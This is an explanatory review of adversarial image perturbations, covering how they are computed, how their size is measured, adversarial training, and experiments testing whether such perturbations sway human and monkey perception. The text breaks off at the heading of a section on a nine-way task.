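# Adversarial examples for human brains: what perception experiments and neural control studies show

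## What an adversarial example is, and what would count as one for a brain

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model to which someone has made a small, computed change so that the model gives a wrong answer. The best-known case is a photograph of a panda, which Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) reprint in their review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*. The image classifier GoogLeNet labels the original correctly but labels the altered copy a gibbon with high confidence, although a person can see no difference between the two. The change is smaller than one step on the 256-step scale that ordinary image files use for each colour value, so a standard file could not store it, as Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*.

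Most researchers who study such images treat them as a fault in software, but a smaller group asks whether they exist for people and monkeys too. The fact that people still see a panda doesn't settle the question, because Goodfellow and colleagues computed that alteration from the internal workings of GoogLeNet. Nobody has ever computed one from the internal workings of a brain. Doing so would require a way to compute the alteration and a standard for deciding whether it worked, and setting the standard is at least as difficult as finding the method.

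### Computing a perturbation

An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Classifiers trained on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, commonly take colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the input is 150,528 numbers. Making a single pixel a little redder shifts the probabilities very slightly. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) start from this fact when they explain in plain terms how adversarial images are made, in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*.

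A loss is a single number that measures how wrong the classifier's output is. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label, so it is near zero when the classifier is confident and right. Training adjusts the classifier's internal weights to lower the loss while the pictures stay fixed, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to raise the loss. The gradient gives the direction for that change. It is a list of 150,528 slopes, one for each colour value, and a computer can calculate them all in one backward pass through the network.

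One step along the gradient is rarely the best that an attacker can do, because the slopes change as the picture changes. So the program takes many small steps. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, write the standard procedure, projected gradient descent, as

$$\delta_{k+1} \leftarrow \mathrm{Proj}_{\epsilon}\left(\delta_k + \eta \nabla_{\delta}\, L\left(f(x+\delta_k),\, y\right)\right)$$

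Here $x$ is the original picture, $y$ its correct label, $f$ the classifier, $L$ the loss, $\delta_k$ the perturbation after $k$ steps and $\eta$ the step size. The projection pulls the perturbation back whenever it grows past the allowed size $\epsilon$. The attack ran for 200 to 2,000 steps, depending on the allowed size, and a batch of 100 pictures took under five minutes on one graphics processor.

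As written, the formula gives an untargeted perturbation, which pushes the classifier away from the right answer without selecting a particular wrong one. For a targeted perturbation, the attacker replaces $y$ with a chosen wrong label, such as "gibbon", and steps in the direction that lowers the loss, so that the probability of "gibbon" rises.

Changes too small to see can together have a large effect on the loss. To a first approximation, the change in the loss is the sum of slope times change over all 150,528 values. A computed perturbation gives every term in this sum the same sign, so the tiny terms can add up to a large total, whereas random noise produces a mix of positive and negative terms that mostly cancel.

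### Norms and budgets

Without a limit on the change, the task would be trivial, because an attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. This limit is called the perturbation budget, and researchers state it in one of two main ways. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single colour value, so a budget of 16 levels lets every value change by up to 16 on the scale from 0 to 255. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It limits the overall change, so an attacker can change some values much more than others.

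The two kinds of budget must be converted to a common scale before experiments can be compared. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo scale pixel values from 0 to 1, and their main budget is an L2 norm of 30. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the largest possible distance between two such images (all black against all white) is the square root of 150,528, or about 388. Spread evenly, a budget of 30 changes each value by 30/388, or about 0.077. This is a root-mean-square change of about 20 levels on the 255-level scale. The table compares this change with the per-pixel limits in two other studies of human observers, with all figures calculated for a 224 by 224 colour image.

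| Limit on the change | Largest change to one value (levels) | Root-mean-square change (levels) | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 2 levels (Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest) | 2 | at most 2 | at most 3 |
| L-infinity, 16 levels (Veerabadran and colleagues, largest with unlimited viewing) | 16 | at most 16 | at most 24 |
| L2, 30 (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo) | up to 255 | at most 20 | at most 30 |
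| L-infinity, 32 levels (Elsayed and colleagues) | 32 | at most 32 | at most 49 |
| Typical distance between two ImageNet photographs | up to 255 | about 85 | about 130 |

An L2 budget of 30 thus falls between the 16-level and 32-level limits in total size, but it allows larger changes to individual pixels than either does. An attacker could use all of it to turn 900 values from black to white, which is a patch of about 17 by 17 pixels, or to change a quarter of the picture by 39 levels and leave the rest alone. A limit of 16 levels per pixel rules out both, so the L2 budget leaves more room to redraw part of an object.

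Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo computed perturbations at L2 budgets from 0.1 to 50. They concentrated on those up to 30 because they estimate that random perturbations up to about that size leave human object recognition intact. Most researchers had presumed human perception to be stable within this range. Work on classifiers alone uses much smaller budgets, and a usual test changes each pixel by at most four levels (an L2 distance of at most 6).

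### Access, transfer and adversarial training

All of this assumes that the attacker has the network's weights. Researchers call this a white-box attack, and they call it a black-box attack when the attacker can observe only the outputs. The US standards institute uses the same division in its taxonomy of attacks (NIST, 2025). A perturbation computed on one network often works on another that played no part in computing it. This is called transfer, and black-box attacks would be much harder without it. Elsayed and colleagues cite earlier work showing that perturbations transfer to networks with a different architecture or different training images, and that some made for a neural network even work on a decision tree, which is an entirely different kind of program. Computing the perturbation against several networks at once makes transfer more likely, since a change that raises the loss in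 five networks will probably raise it in a sixth.

The reason to think brains might have adversarial examples is that these examples can transfer between models. A perturbation that exploited only the quirks of one model's weights would not work on another.

The main defence is adversarial training. In each round, the training program computes perturbations against the current network, adds them to the training pictures, and adjusts the weights so that the network gives the perturbed pictures their original labels. Computing new perturbations every round takes a lot of computation. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, who trained networks at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10 with seven to ten attack steps each time, report that training took about eight days on four processors. Their study uses one budget for training the network and another for the pictures that they later computed with it and showed to people.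 A network trained at a budget of 3 can produce perturbations of size 30.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) still counts adversarial training among the most widely used defences, but the training gives only partial protection. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of four strong adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers on a sample of 1,000 pictures. The best, Swin-L, classifies 79.7% of clean pictures correctly, and 62.3% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, when each pixel can change by up to four levels. The weakest falls from 71.0% to 42.2%. Networks without adversarial training (called ordinary networks below) do far worse under attack.

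### A system without gradients

In people and monkeys, object recognition depends on the ventral stream, a chain of visual areas that runs from the back of the brain forwards along its lower side. Neurons in V1, the first cortical area, respond to short edges at a particular angle in a small part of the visual field. Further along, V4 contains neurons tuned to the curvature of an object's boundary, as *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model* describes. In the last area, the inferior temporal cortex (IT), some neurons respond to whole objects or faces and keep responding when the object changes position or size, according to recordings reviewed in *Computational modeling of the neural representation of object shape*. An electrode in these areas often picks up several neurons at once, so experimenters usually refer to a neural site rather than a single neuron.

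Nobody can run the formula above on this system, because the backward pass needs the strength of every connection between the retina and the answer, and neuroscientists have nothing close to that for any primate. One could try to measure the slopes by changing one colour value at a time and recording the response. At one picture per second, a single gradient for a 224 by 224 image would take about 42 hours, and 2,000 steps would take nine and a half years without a break. Those times also assume noise-free readings. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) point out in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* that human responses are partly random and depend on what the observer saw before, so the effect of making one pixel slightly redder would be too small to detect.

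Researchers have found two ways round this. One is to compute the perturbation on an artificial classifier, the guide model, then show the perturbed image to people and hope that it affects them too. Elsayed and colleagues used ten networks together. In front of each they put a layer that blurs the picture towards its edges, as the eye does, so that the perturbation could not depend on detail that a viewer never receives. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo used one network at a time and varied its adversarial training.

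The other way is to fit a model to recordings. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial images for the primate brain*, recorded 22 neurons in the IT cortex of one macaque while it looked at a few thousand pictures. They then fitted a linear map from the last convolutional layer of a standard network to those responses. On pictures held out of the fitting, predicted and actual responses correlated at 0.70. Such an encoding model has gradients from the predicted neural responses to the pixels. Yuan and colleagues call the method a gray-box attack because it uses partial knowledge of the system. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, used this approach in a two-day procedure. They recorded typically ten IT sites on the first day, fitted the model and computed the new pictures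 overnight, and showed them to the same animal on the second day.

Either way, the perturbation is optimised on a model and only then tested on a brain, so a success is more informative than a failure. A perturbation that changes what people report shows that a change of that size can do so. If reports don't change, people's perception may be stable, or the model may have chosen an ineffective direction. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo therefore call their estimates lower bounds on human sensitivity. Repeated failure with one kind of network is evidence about that kind of network, but only weak evidence about whether a better model would succeed.

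### Who decides what the right answer is

Suppose that an altered photograph of a dog makes most people say "cat". Have they made a mistake?

A classifier's errors are easy to identify because the correct labels come from people. Wiyatno and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input that causes an error while still resembling a valid input to a human. This approach fails when applied to people, because if the correct label is whatever people say, they are never wrong. Yuan and colleagues remark that adversarial images for humans cannot exist under such a definition.

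Elsayed and colleagues try to define a mistake independently of human opinion. They define an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistake. The definition doesn't require disagreement with people, or that the change be invisible, since any change that alters what people see is visible. For example, whether a number is prime has a correct answer, though hurried people often get it wrong. Object recognition lacks such an independent standard, because an altered photograph no longer records a real scene and it is hard to say what the true class of its object could be. By convention, they therefore treat the label people gave the clean picture as correct, assuming that the perturbation is too small to have changed the true class. Yuan and colleagues don't rely on a true class at all. They start with a picture that everyone classifies the same way and ask how small a change is enough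 to alter the response.

Both proposals compare the answer with the one for the clean original, but they measure different things. For example, one short stroke turns a capital O into a Q. If the stroke is black on white, 20 pixels long and 4 wide, its L2 size is about 15, half of the budget of 30. Everyone's answer changes to Q, which is correct. This is a large effect from a small change by the measure of Yuan and colleagues. It would count as an error under the convention of Elsayed and colleagues, but only because the convention relies on the original answer still being correct, and here it isn't.

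*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows what can go wrong when a norm does not match the class boundaries set by an oracle, its term for the source of true labels. Around some images, every image within the norm bound belongs to the same true class. Around others, the true boundary runs through the bounded region, so a network that gives the same answer across the whole region is wrong on the far side. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes this failure as the complement of another, in which a classifier changes its answer although the object has not changed.

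Whether a perturbation changes what a picture actually shows may depend on the guide model. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) analyses a simplified classification problem and finds that perturbations computed on an ordinary classifier alter weak, incidental features and leave the true label unchanged, whereas those computed on a robust classifier alter the features that define the label. If real networks behave the same way, an adversarially trained guide will tend to add something cat-like to the picture, and a person who then answers "cat" may be reporting what is there.

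The best candidate for a meaningful definition of error in people probably comes from the design of Elsayed and colleagues, who chose perturbations they judged small enough that a viewer with unlimited time would still give the original label. An error is then an answer that the same people would take back after a longer look. This definition works for brief glimpses, but it oddly excludes effects that last however long people look, even though these are more impressive demonstrations of sensitivity.

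### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos give the strictest definition of an adversarial example for humans, which is the definition for machines unchanged. Let $i$ be an arbitrary image that the observer classifies correctly. A targeted adversarial example is an image $i+\delta$ that the observer assigns to a different class chosen in advance, where the norm of $\delta$ is no larger than a small $\epsilon$. For an untargeted example, any wrong class will do. With the L-infinity norm of $\delta$ limited to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, they made ResNet-50, a standard network, label a photograph of bananas as a baseball, a power drill or an African crocodile, whichever they chose.

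The crocodile conjecture holds that no perturbation within that budget will make a human observer classify the bananas as a crocodile. More generally, it holds that a tiny perturbation cannot make people classify an arbitrary image as an arbitrary other category. Wichmann and Geirhos grant that, strictly speaking, the answer is unknown, but they call such examples "exceedingly unlikely". They argue that people recognise objects chiefly by shape, and that tiny changes to pixel values cannot move an object's outline very far. They would change their minds if observers, asked to choose between "banana" and "crocodile", chose "crocodile" after looking straight at the picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds, with the budget at 0.01 in the L-infinity norm.

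Wichmann and Geirhos spend much of their discussion on what should not count as an adversarial example. They praise "Natural Adversarial Examples", a well-known collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, but they reject its name because everyone makes errors on hard images, and nobody had to compute anything to cause these errors. They exclude ambiguous images because these already lie near a boundary between categories, so they tip easily from one reading to the other. Examples are the duck-rabbit drawing and a picture halfway between a cat and a dog, such as the one in early versions of the paper by Elsayed and colleagues. Adversarial examples are troubling in machines because an attacker can start from any picture, even one that plainly shows a banana. They also exclude visual illusions on similar grounds, since illusions are particular stimuli that no one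 can produce from an arbitrary photograph. These exclusions matter to Wichmann and Geirhos because loose use of the term has led others to claim a deep similarity between networks and human vision.

The exclusions seem right, and the conjecture is clear enough to test, but it is narrower than its slogan, "no adversarial examples for humans". A budget of 0.01 is about two and a half levels out of 255, or an L2 distance of at most 3.9 for an image of the usual size. The budget of 30 in Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo is nearly eight times as large, so their experiments could succeed completely without refuting the conjecture. The test conditions also don't specify how often observers must answer "crocodile". An increase from 1% to 4% of answers would be a real effect of the perturbation, but few people would describe it as seeing a crocodile. Because the conjecture denies that such examples exist, one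 good demonstration would refute it, while failed attempts support it only as far as one trusts the guide models they used.

### What to ask of an experiment

How much an experiment shows depends on five properties. The first is the size of the change, because a result at one budget may not hold at a smaller one. Sizes must be converted to a common scale before they can be compared. Yuan and colleagues, for instance, report size as a mean squared error, with a maximum of 100. This equals a root-mean-square change of 10 levels, half of what an L2 budget of 30 allows.

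The size of a perturbation is a poor predictor of how visible it is. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which studies attacks on models that process images and text together, includes two checks with human viewers. In one, people sorted 50 pictures into perturbed and clean. They marked 42% of the perturbed pictures as perturbed when each pixel could change by up to 16 levels, and 27.4% when the limit was 8. In the other, all the pictures had the 16-level limit but came from four attack methods, and each viewer picked the 20 out of 40 that looked most perturbed. Viewers picked 84% of the pictures from one method and about 30% from each of two others. Because everyone had to pick exactly half, these figures rank the methods and are not detection rates, but the differences are large for pictures with the same limit. Visibility also affects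 what participants' answers mean. Veerabadran and colleagues object that the alterations in some earlier studies were obvious enough for participants to guess how other people would respond, and such a guess doesn't show what the participants themselves perceived.

An increase in errors may mean only that the perturbation made the picture harder to recognize. A directed effect pushes viewers toward a particular wrong answer, and how well an experiment can show this depends on the answers it offers. If the only options are "dog" and "cat", a viewer who can no longer make out the dog will say "cat" half the time. To control for this, Elsayed and colleagues turned the perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its size and texture but breaks its fit to the picture. They also ran trials in which neither option was correct and checked whether the perturbation affected which one viewers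 chose. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo offered nine categories, which lowers chance to 11% and makes consistent choices of one category hard to explain by confusion.

Elsayed and colleagues showed pictures for 63 milliseconds, followed by flashing masks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo showed them for 200 milliseconds and Yuan and colleagues for one second, while Veerabadran and colleagues set no time limit in part of their study. Researchers use short exposures because they leave the brain little time for feedback between areas, which is believed to make its processing more like that of a feedforward network. Short exposures also lead people to make enough mistakes for small influences to show up in their answers. People then make mistakes on unaltered pictures too, so the results apply to brief viewing.

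Whether the original object is still visible is the hardest of the five to establish, and few experiments test it directly. A perturbation can cover the parts of a dog that distinguish it from a cat, or draw a cat over them. In either case, an observer who answers "cat" has responded sensibly to a different picture. Researchers can check for this by showing the perturbed image to other people, with no time limit or list of options, and asking them what it shows. If they say "a dog, with some odd smudges", the dog is still visible and the first group's answers need another explanation.

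## Perturbations computed on ordinary networks and shown to people

Most of the evidence on whether perturbations from ordinary networks affect people comes from two studies by one group of researchers, many of them at Google. The 2023 paper has eleven authors, including all seven from the 2018 paper. In the 2018 study, people glimpsed one photograph and named the object in it. Most of the 2023 experiments gave people unlimited time to choose between two nearly identical photographs. Both studies found an effect in the direction the networks predicted, but the two tasks measure different things.

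### Brief glimpses

Elsayed and colleagues used three pairs of familiar objects: dogs and cats, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. ImageNet's classes are much narrower (120 are dog breeds), so the researchers added up each network's probabilities for all the breeds to get one probability for "dog". They also removed photographs whose colours gave away the answer, such as those with large green lawns, nearly all of which showed dogs.

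The ten guide models were all convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the whole picture. The program averaged their scores and searched for a perturbation that made the average favour the wrong member of the pair, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat. The researchers kept a perturbed picture only if it fooled all ten networks. The layer that imitates the retina blurred each part of the picture about as much as the eye does when a viewer looks at the centre from 61 centimetres away.

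Each perturbation changed pixel values by up to 32 levels, enough for viewers to notice on the screen. The researchers also reduced the contrast of every photograph, compressing its pixel values into the range from 40 to 215 so that adding 32 levels to the brightest pixels would not push them off the scale. A change of 32 levels is about 18% of that range, compared with 13% of the full range.

Thirty-eight people took part, and each completed between 140 and 950 trials. Each trial began with a cross at the centre of the screen. The picture then appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten random high-contrast patterns of 20 milliseconds each. After the last pattern, the participant had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

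The pictures came in four kinds. The first had no perturbation, the second had a perturbation towards the wrong member of the pair, and the third had that perturbation upside down (the flipped control). The fourth showed something outside the pair, so neither button was correct. For example, participants had to answer "cat" or "dog" for a photograph of an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". The perturbation limit for the fourth kind was slightly higher, at 40 levels.

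If noise alone caused the mistakes, people would find pictures with a flipped perturbation as hard as those with the perturbation the right way up. Networks hardly react to a flipped perturbation. Elsayed and colleagues tested two networks that had not been used to compute the perturbations, and these classified 85 to 95% of the pictures correctly when the perturbation was flipped, but only 6 to 17% when it was the right way up.

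People showed the same pattern much more weakly. There were 91 cases, counting each participant once for every pair of classes they worked on. Accuracy was lower on perturbed pictures than on unaltered ones in 69 cases, and lower than on flipped ones in 61. The difference from the flipped control was clear for pets and vegetables (p < 0.001) and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). Veerabadran and colleagues present the same data again as their Experiment 1, so that experiment is not an independent replication. They estimate that people's error rate was on average 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the flipped control (95% confidence interval). For the two test networks, it was 72 to 89 points higher, depending on the network and the pair.

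When neither button was correct, participants chose the perturbation's target class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes. The bias was strongest for spiders and snakes, which is a little odd since this pair had the weakest result in the other comparison. It was statistically reliable among quick answers but not among slow ones. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people answered faster when the perturbation had worked and they felt more confident. They cite a perfect inverse correlation between response time and bias across the three pairs, but three data points are weak evidence.

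### Hiding the dog or suggesting the cat

The flipped control cannot rule out that a perturbation just hides useful detail. Suppose the perturbation smears a dog's muzzle. When it is turned upside down, the smear lands on the grass and hides nothing useful. Participants would then make more errors with the original perturbation than with the flipped one, although nothing in either picture looks like a cat.

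The aeroplane trials avoid this problem. Degrading an image of an aeroplane gives nobody a reason to choose "dog" over "cat", so a bias towards "dog" must come from something in the perturbation that people associate with dogs. But participants had to press one of the buttons even if they clearly saw an aeroplane, so these trials show that the perturbation biases answers in a particular direction, not that anyone mistook the object. The ordinary trials show real mistakes, but the perturbation may have caused them just by hiding detail. Neither condition alone shows that features added by the perturbation make people mistake one object for another.

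One picture in the 2018 paper looks like a case of that. It shows a spider, and four of the six people who briefly saw the perturbed version called it a snake. So did one of the four people who saw the unaltered version. Only ten people saw either version, and the picture was chosen because the perturbation worked, so it is little more than an illustration.

Elsayed and colleagues had little evidence for their judgement that people with unlimited time would still give the original label. They invited readers to look at the printed examples, and they surveyed 13 participants about the spider after the experiment. Veerabadran and colleagues later ran the cat and dog task with no time limit on 50 people recruited online. Error rates were 13.5% for the perturbed pictures and 8.9% for the flipped ones, so they accept that some of the effect in Experiment 1 may come from perturbations obscuring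 parts of the picture.

That seems to me, on the numbers, a bigger concession than it sounds.

The 4.6-point gap found without a time limit is within the range of 4 to 9 points found with brief viewing. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different participants and settings, but much of the effect with cats and dogs may remain when people look for longer.

Elsayed and colleagues proposed that feedback and sideways connections in the visual cortex, which need time to act, might protect people who can look for longer. They also allowed that such people might be just as vulnerable, but to perturbations that a network without those connections cannot produce. Both ideas assume that the effect of these perturbations fades with longer viewing, so if it mostly persists, there is less for either to explain.

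### Two pictures and no time limit

In Experiments 2 to 4, Veerabadran and colleagues no longer relied on people making mistakes. They showed two altered copies of the same photograph side by side until the participant chose one. Both copies plainly show the same object, so any consistent preference has to come from the perturbations.

The researchers computed these perturbations on six networks, with limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. At every step the program rotated, shrank and shifted the picture at random, so that the result would not depend on the screen or viewing angle. Each participant judged 96 pairs online, plus eight with an obvious answer, such as an unaltered dog beside an unaltered cat. The program ended the session of anyone who failed one of these checks (two in Experiment 4) and discarded their data.

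| Experiment | The two pictures (example) | Question | Participants | Expected choices above 50%, all limits together (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat perturbed to be more cat-like, and the same cat perturbed to be less so | Which is more cat-like? | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| 3 | An omelette perturbed towards "cat", and the omelette with that perturbation mirrored left to right | Which is more cat-like? | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
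| 4 | An omelette perturbed towards "cat", and the omelette perturbed towards "truck" | Which is more cat-like? In other blocks: which is more truck-like? | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

The answers in Experiment 2 might depend on a trivial difference between the pictures. If one perturbation happens to sharpen the picture and the other blurs it, the sharper cat will look more like a cat. Experiment 3 removes that difference by using the same perturbation in both pictures, but mirrored left to right in one of them. Mirroring is a stricter control than turning the perturbation upside down, because the left and right halves of a photograph tend to resemble each other more than the top and bottom do.

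Perturbations of equal size can be unequally visible. In a separate test, people judged the unmirrored pictures in Experiment 3 to be more distorted, so participants might have picked whichever picture looked more damaged. Veerabadran and colleagues report a control that gives evidence against this explanation, but Experiment 4 gives stronger evidence. It uses the same pair of pictures for two questions, one about "cat" and one about "truck". A viewer who always picks the more distorted picture, or the sharper one, gives the same answer to both questions and so scores 50% overall. To do better, the viewer must get some information from the perturbations about which picture goes with which word.

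It is still unclear how specific that information is. Each pair of targets in Experiment 4 combined an animal with a manufactured object: sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, and elephant and clock. A viewer who linked curved, furry-looking marks with animals and straight ones with objects would score above 50% without detecting anything particular to cats. The 2018 aeroplane trials did use closely related pairs such as cat and dog, but with perturbations of up to 40 levels. Participants in the later study also knew that the researchers would compare their answers with a machine's, so they may have guessed what a machine would say.

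The researchers checked other explanations for the preference. It did not seem to come from a few unusual pictures, and pictures with more conspicuous perturbations did not produce a larger bias. The bias for individual pictures also correlated with the preference of a network that was not used to compute the perturbations, but the correlations were weak (0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in the three experiments), so the network's preference is a poor predictor of which pictures will sway people.

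### What a few points above 50% mean

The bias grew with the perturbation limit in all three experiments. With a limit of two levels, participants in Experiment 4 made the choice that the perturbation favoured on 52% of trials. The average over all four limits was about 56%, so if each limit had the same number of trials, the average over the three larger ones was about 57%. In a talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who co-wrote the study, puts the bias at two levels at 2 to 3%. He also showed his audience a pair of pictures and estimated that about 50% more people raised their hands for the one perturbed towards "cat" than for the other. That would be about 60% of the hands raised, far more than 52%, but he tested only one pair, and people in the audience could see each other's hands.

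For one viewer on one trial, 52% is almost indistinguishable from guessing. A viewer would score 52% if the perturbation determined the answer on 4% of trials and they guessed on the other 96%. A researcher would need about 4,900 trials to have an 80% chance of distinguishing such a viewer from someone who only guesses. At 56%, they would need about 540, still several times what any participant completed. The effect is detectable because each experiment combined data from nearly 400 people.

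A network that the researchers had not used to compute the perturbations made the same kind of choice at two levels, and its choices agreed with the perturbations on 85.3% of trials. Veerabadran and colleagues note that inattentive participants move the human figure towards 50%, but they call this a minor factor. The arithmetic supports this, because if people were as sensitive as the network whenever they paid attention, they would have to be inattentive on about 94% of trials to end up at 52%.

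These results don't show that anyone saw a cat. In a separate task, participants made relatively few errors when naming the object in single perturbed pictures, even at 16 levels. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, report that participants in the two-picture task typically felt their choices were arbitrary. They suggest that a viewer sees a vase of flowers while some activity in the brain carries "a hint of cat".

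That may be right, but a forced-choice task is designed to detect signals too weak to notice. Someone who lifts two parcels that differ by a few grams will pick the heavier one slightly more than half the time while feeling that she is guessing. Nobody would say she had misjudged either weight. Similarly, a preference for one omelette over another shows that the perturbation reached some process that influences choice, but not that the omelette looked like something else.

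These experiments therefore do not refute the crocodile conjecture of Wichmann and Geirhos. A perturbation of two levels is within their budget of about two and a half, and viewers had unlimited time, but the conjecture concerns what people say a picture shows. Even much larger perturbations caused few errors on that measure.

### Shape, edges and image statistics

Veerabadran and colleagues then asked which kind of network produces perturbations that influence people most. They compared convolutional networks, whose design was partly inspired by the visual cortex, with self-attention networks, which come from language processing and let every patch of a picture interact with every other. Both kinds learned from the same photographs and were about equally accurate on ImageNet (86.3% and 86.6%).

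In a version of Experiment 4, perturbations from the convolutional networks produced the predicted choice on 51.5% of trials and those from the self-attention networks on 52.5%. Both figures were reliably above 50%, but the difference between them was not reliable (p = 0.062). Experiment 5 compared the two directly by showing 396 people two copies of a photograph, both perturbed by up to 16 levels towards the same class, one by each kind of network. Participants more often chose the self-attention picture as the more cat-like, and the 95% interval for the difference was 10 to 13 points.

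The researchers attribute this to shape. On Stylized-ImageNet, a set of photographs whose natural textures a program has replaced, the self-attention model relied on shape somewhat more than the convolutional one (46.9% against 41.7%). Its perturbations also contained more edges, often along the outlines of the original object, and participants tended to prefer the picture whose perturbation had the stronger edges, though the correlation was weak (0.16).

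Experiment 5 lacks the check that made Experiment 4 convincing. Both pictures were perturbed toward the same class, so the researchers could not reverse the question and see whether the choice reversed too. A viewer who favoured the picture with more visible structure would have produced the same result. The researchers ruled out differences in brightness and contrast, but edges can attract attention without either. Reliance on shape is a reasonable explanation, but the evidence for it is a modest difference between two models that also differ in other ways.

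After comparing versions of one cat picture made with and without the retinal layer, which imitates the eye, Elsayed and colleagues suspected that the layer was important. But the later study could not detect a reliable increase in bias from adding it.

Because two very different network designs both predicted human choices, Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that a resemblance between the networks' wiring and the brain's cannot be the main reason they did. They propose that people and networks are both sensitive to higher-order statistics of natural images. Unlike average brightness or contrast, these statistics describe how groups of pixels vary together, as they do along a curved outline or across a patch of fur. The conclusion is plausible, but they reached it by elimination. Both kinds of network had learned from the same photographs. A direct test would train networks on different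 photographs and see whether the effect on people changed.

### Later evidence

No independent laboratory appears to have repeated Experiments 2 to 4. *Author Correction* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2024), published five months after the paper, concerns picture credits and missing references. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) has a related aim but uses images synthesised at the boundaries between a network's categories. It is not a replication, because these images are a different kind of stimulus from a clear photograph with a small perturbation.

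The 2018 study found that people with enough time generally answered correctly, but *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) finds that images from common attack methods do fool people. The paper therefore questions whether a network should be marked wrong for changing its answer when people no longer give the perturbed picture its original label either. One possible reason for the overlap, according to the paper, is that people classify objects using a narrower range of detail, from coarse to fine, than networks do, and that this range lies within the networks' range. A perturbation aimed at a network can therefore alter detail that people need.

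*Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, the conference version of a study by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, reports that small perturbations computed on ordinary networks leave people's category reports highly stable. This is compatible with the 52% in Experiment 4, because a perturbation can influence which of two omelette images people choose and still be far too weak to change how they categorize either one.

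## Perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks

When perturbations computed on an ordinary network don't change the category people report, the reason may be human perception or the network used to compute them. To separate these explanations, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo computed perturbations on adversarially trained networks instead, keeping the photographs, the task and the allowed size of change the same. At a size where the ordinary network's perturbations had almost no effect, the new ones made people name a different animal about nine times in ten.

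### What adversarial training does to the gradient

Ordinary training favours any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. A faint texture that is more common in photographs of cats works as well as a pair of ears for identifying them. *Adversarial Examples*, a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of this idea by Ilyas and colleagues. They perturbed pictures until a network misclassified them (birds as bicycles, for example, and bicycles as birds), gave each picture its new, wrong label, and trained a new network only on these pictures. That network classified unaltered photographs well. The perturbations must therefore have contained real information about birds and bicycles, in a form that people don't notice.

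Adversarial training makes such patterns useless. It looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\left(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\,y\right)\right]$$

The inner maximization finds the most damaging perturbation within the training budget $\varepsilon$, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to counter it. Suppose a pattern of pixels, measured along one direction in image space, averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. An attacker with an L2 budget of 3 can push a cat from +1 to −2, so the pattern no longer separates cats from dogs, and training makes the network rely on it less. The network can still use a pattern that averages +10 for cats and −10 for dogs, because the same attack only brings a cat down to +7. Patterns that take a large change to reverse tend to be visible, such as the outline of an ear, and an attacker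 who follows the trained network's gradient changes those patterns. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), in *L-WISE*, call such gradients "perceptually aligned".

*Adversarial Examples* describes an experiment by Madry and colleagues in which an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits resisted perturbations until their L2 size reached about 4. Perturbations of that size removed part of the loop of a 9 to leave a 7 or a 4, or erased the middle left of an 8 to leave a 3. They looked more like edits a person might make to change the digit than like noise, although some meaningless speckle remained.

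However, a pattern can be hard to reverse and still mean nothing to people. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* gives an example from the same kind of digits. The number of bright pixels in a picture is a fairly good predictor of the digit 8, even when every pixel can change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, but people don't recognize an 8 by counting bright pixels. An experiment was therefore needed to find out whether these gradients lead to changes that affect people.

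### The nine-way task

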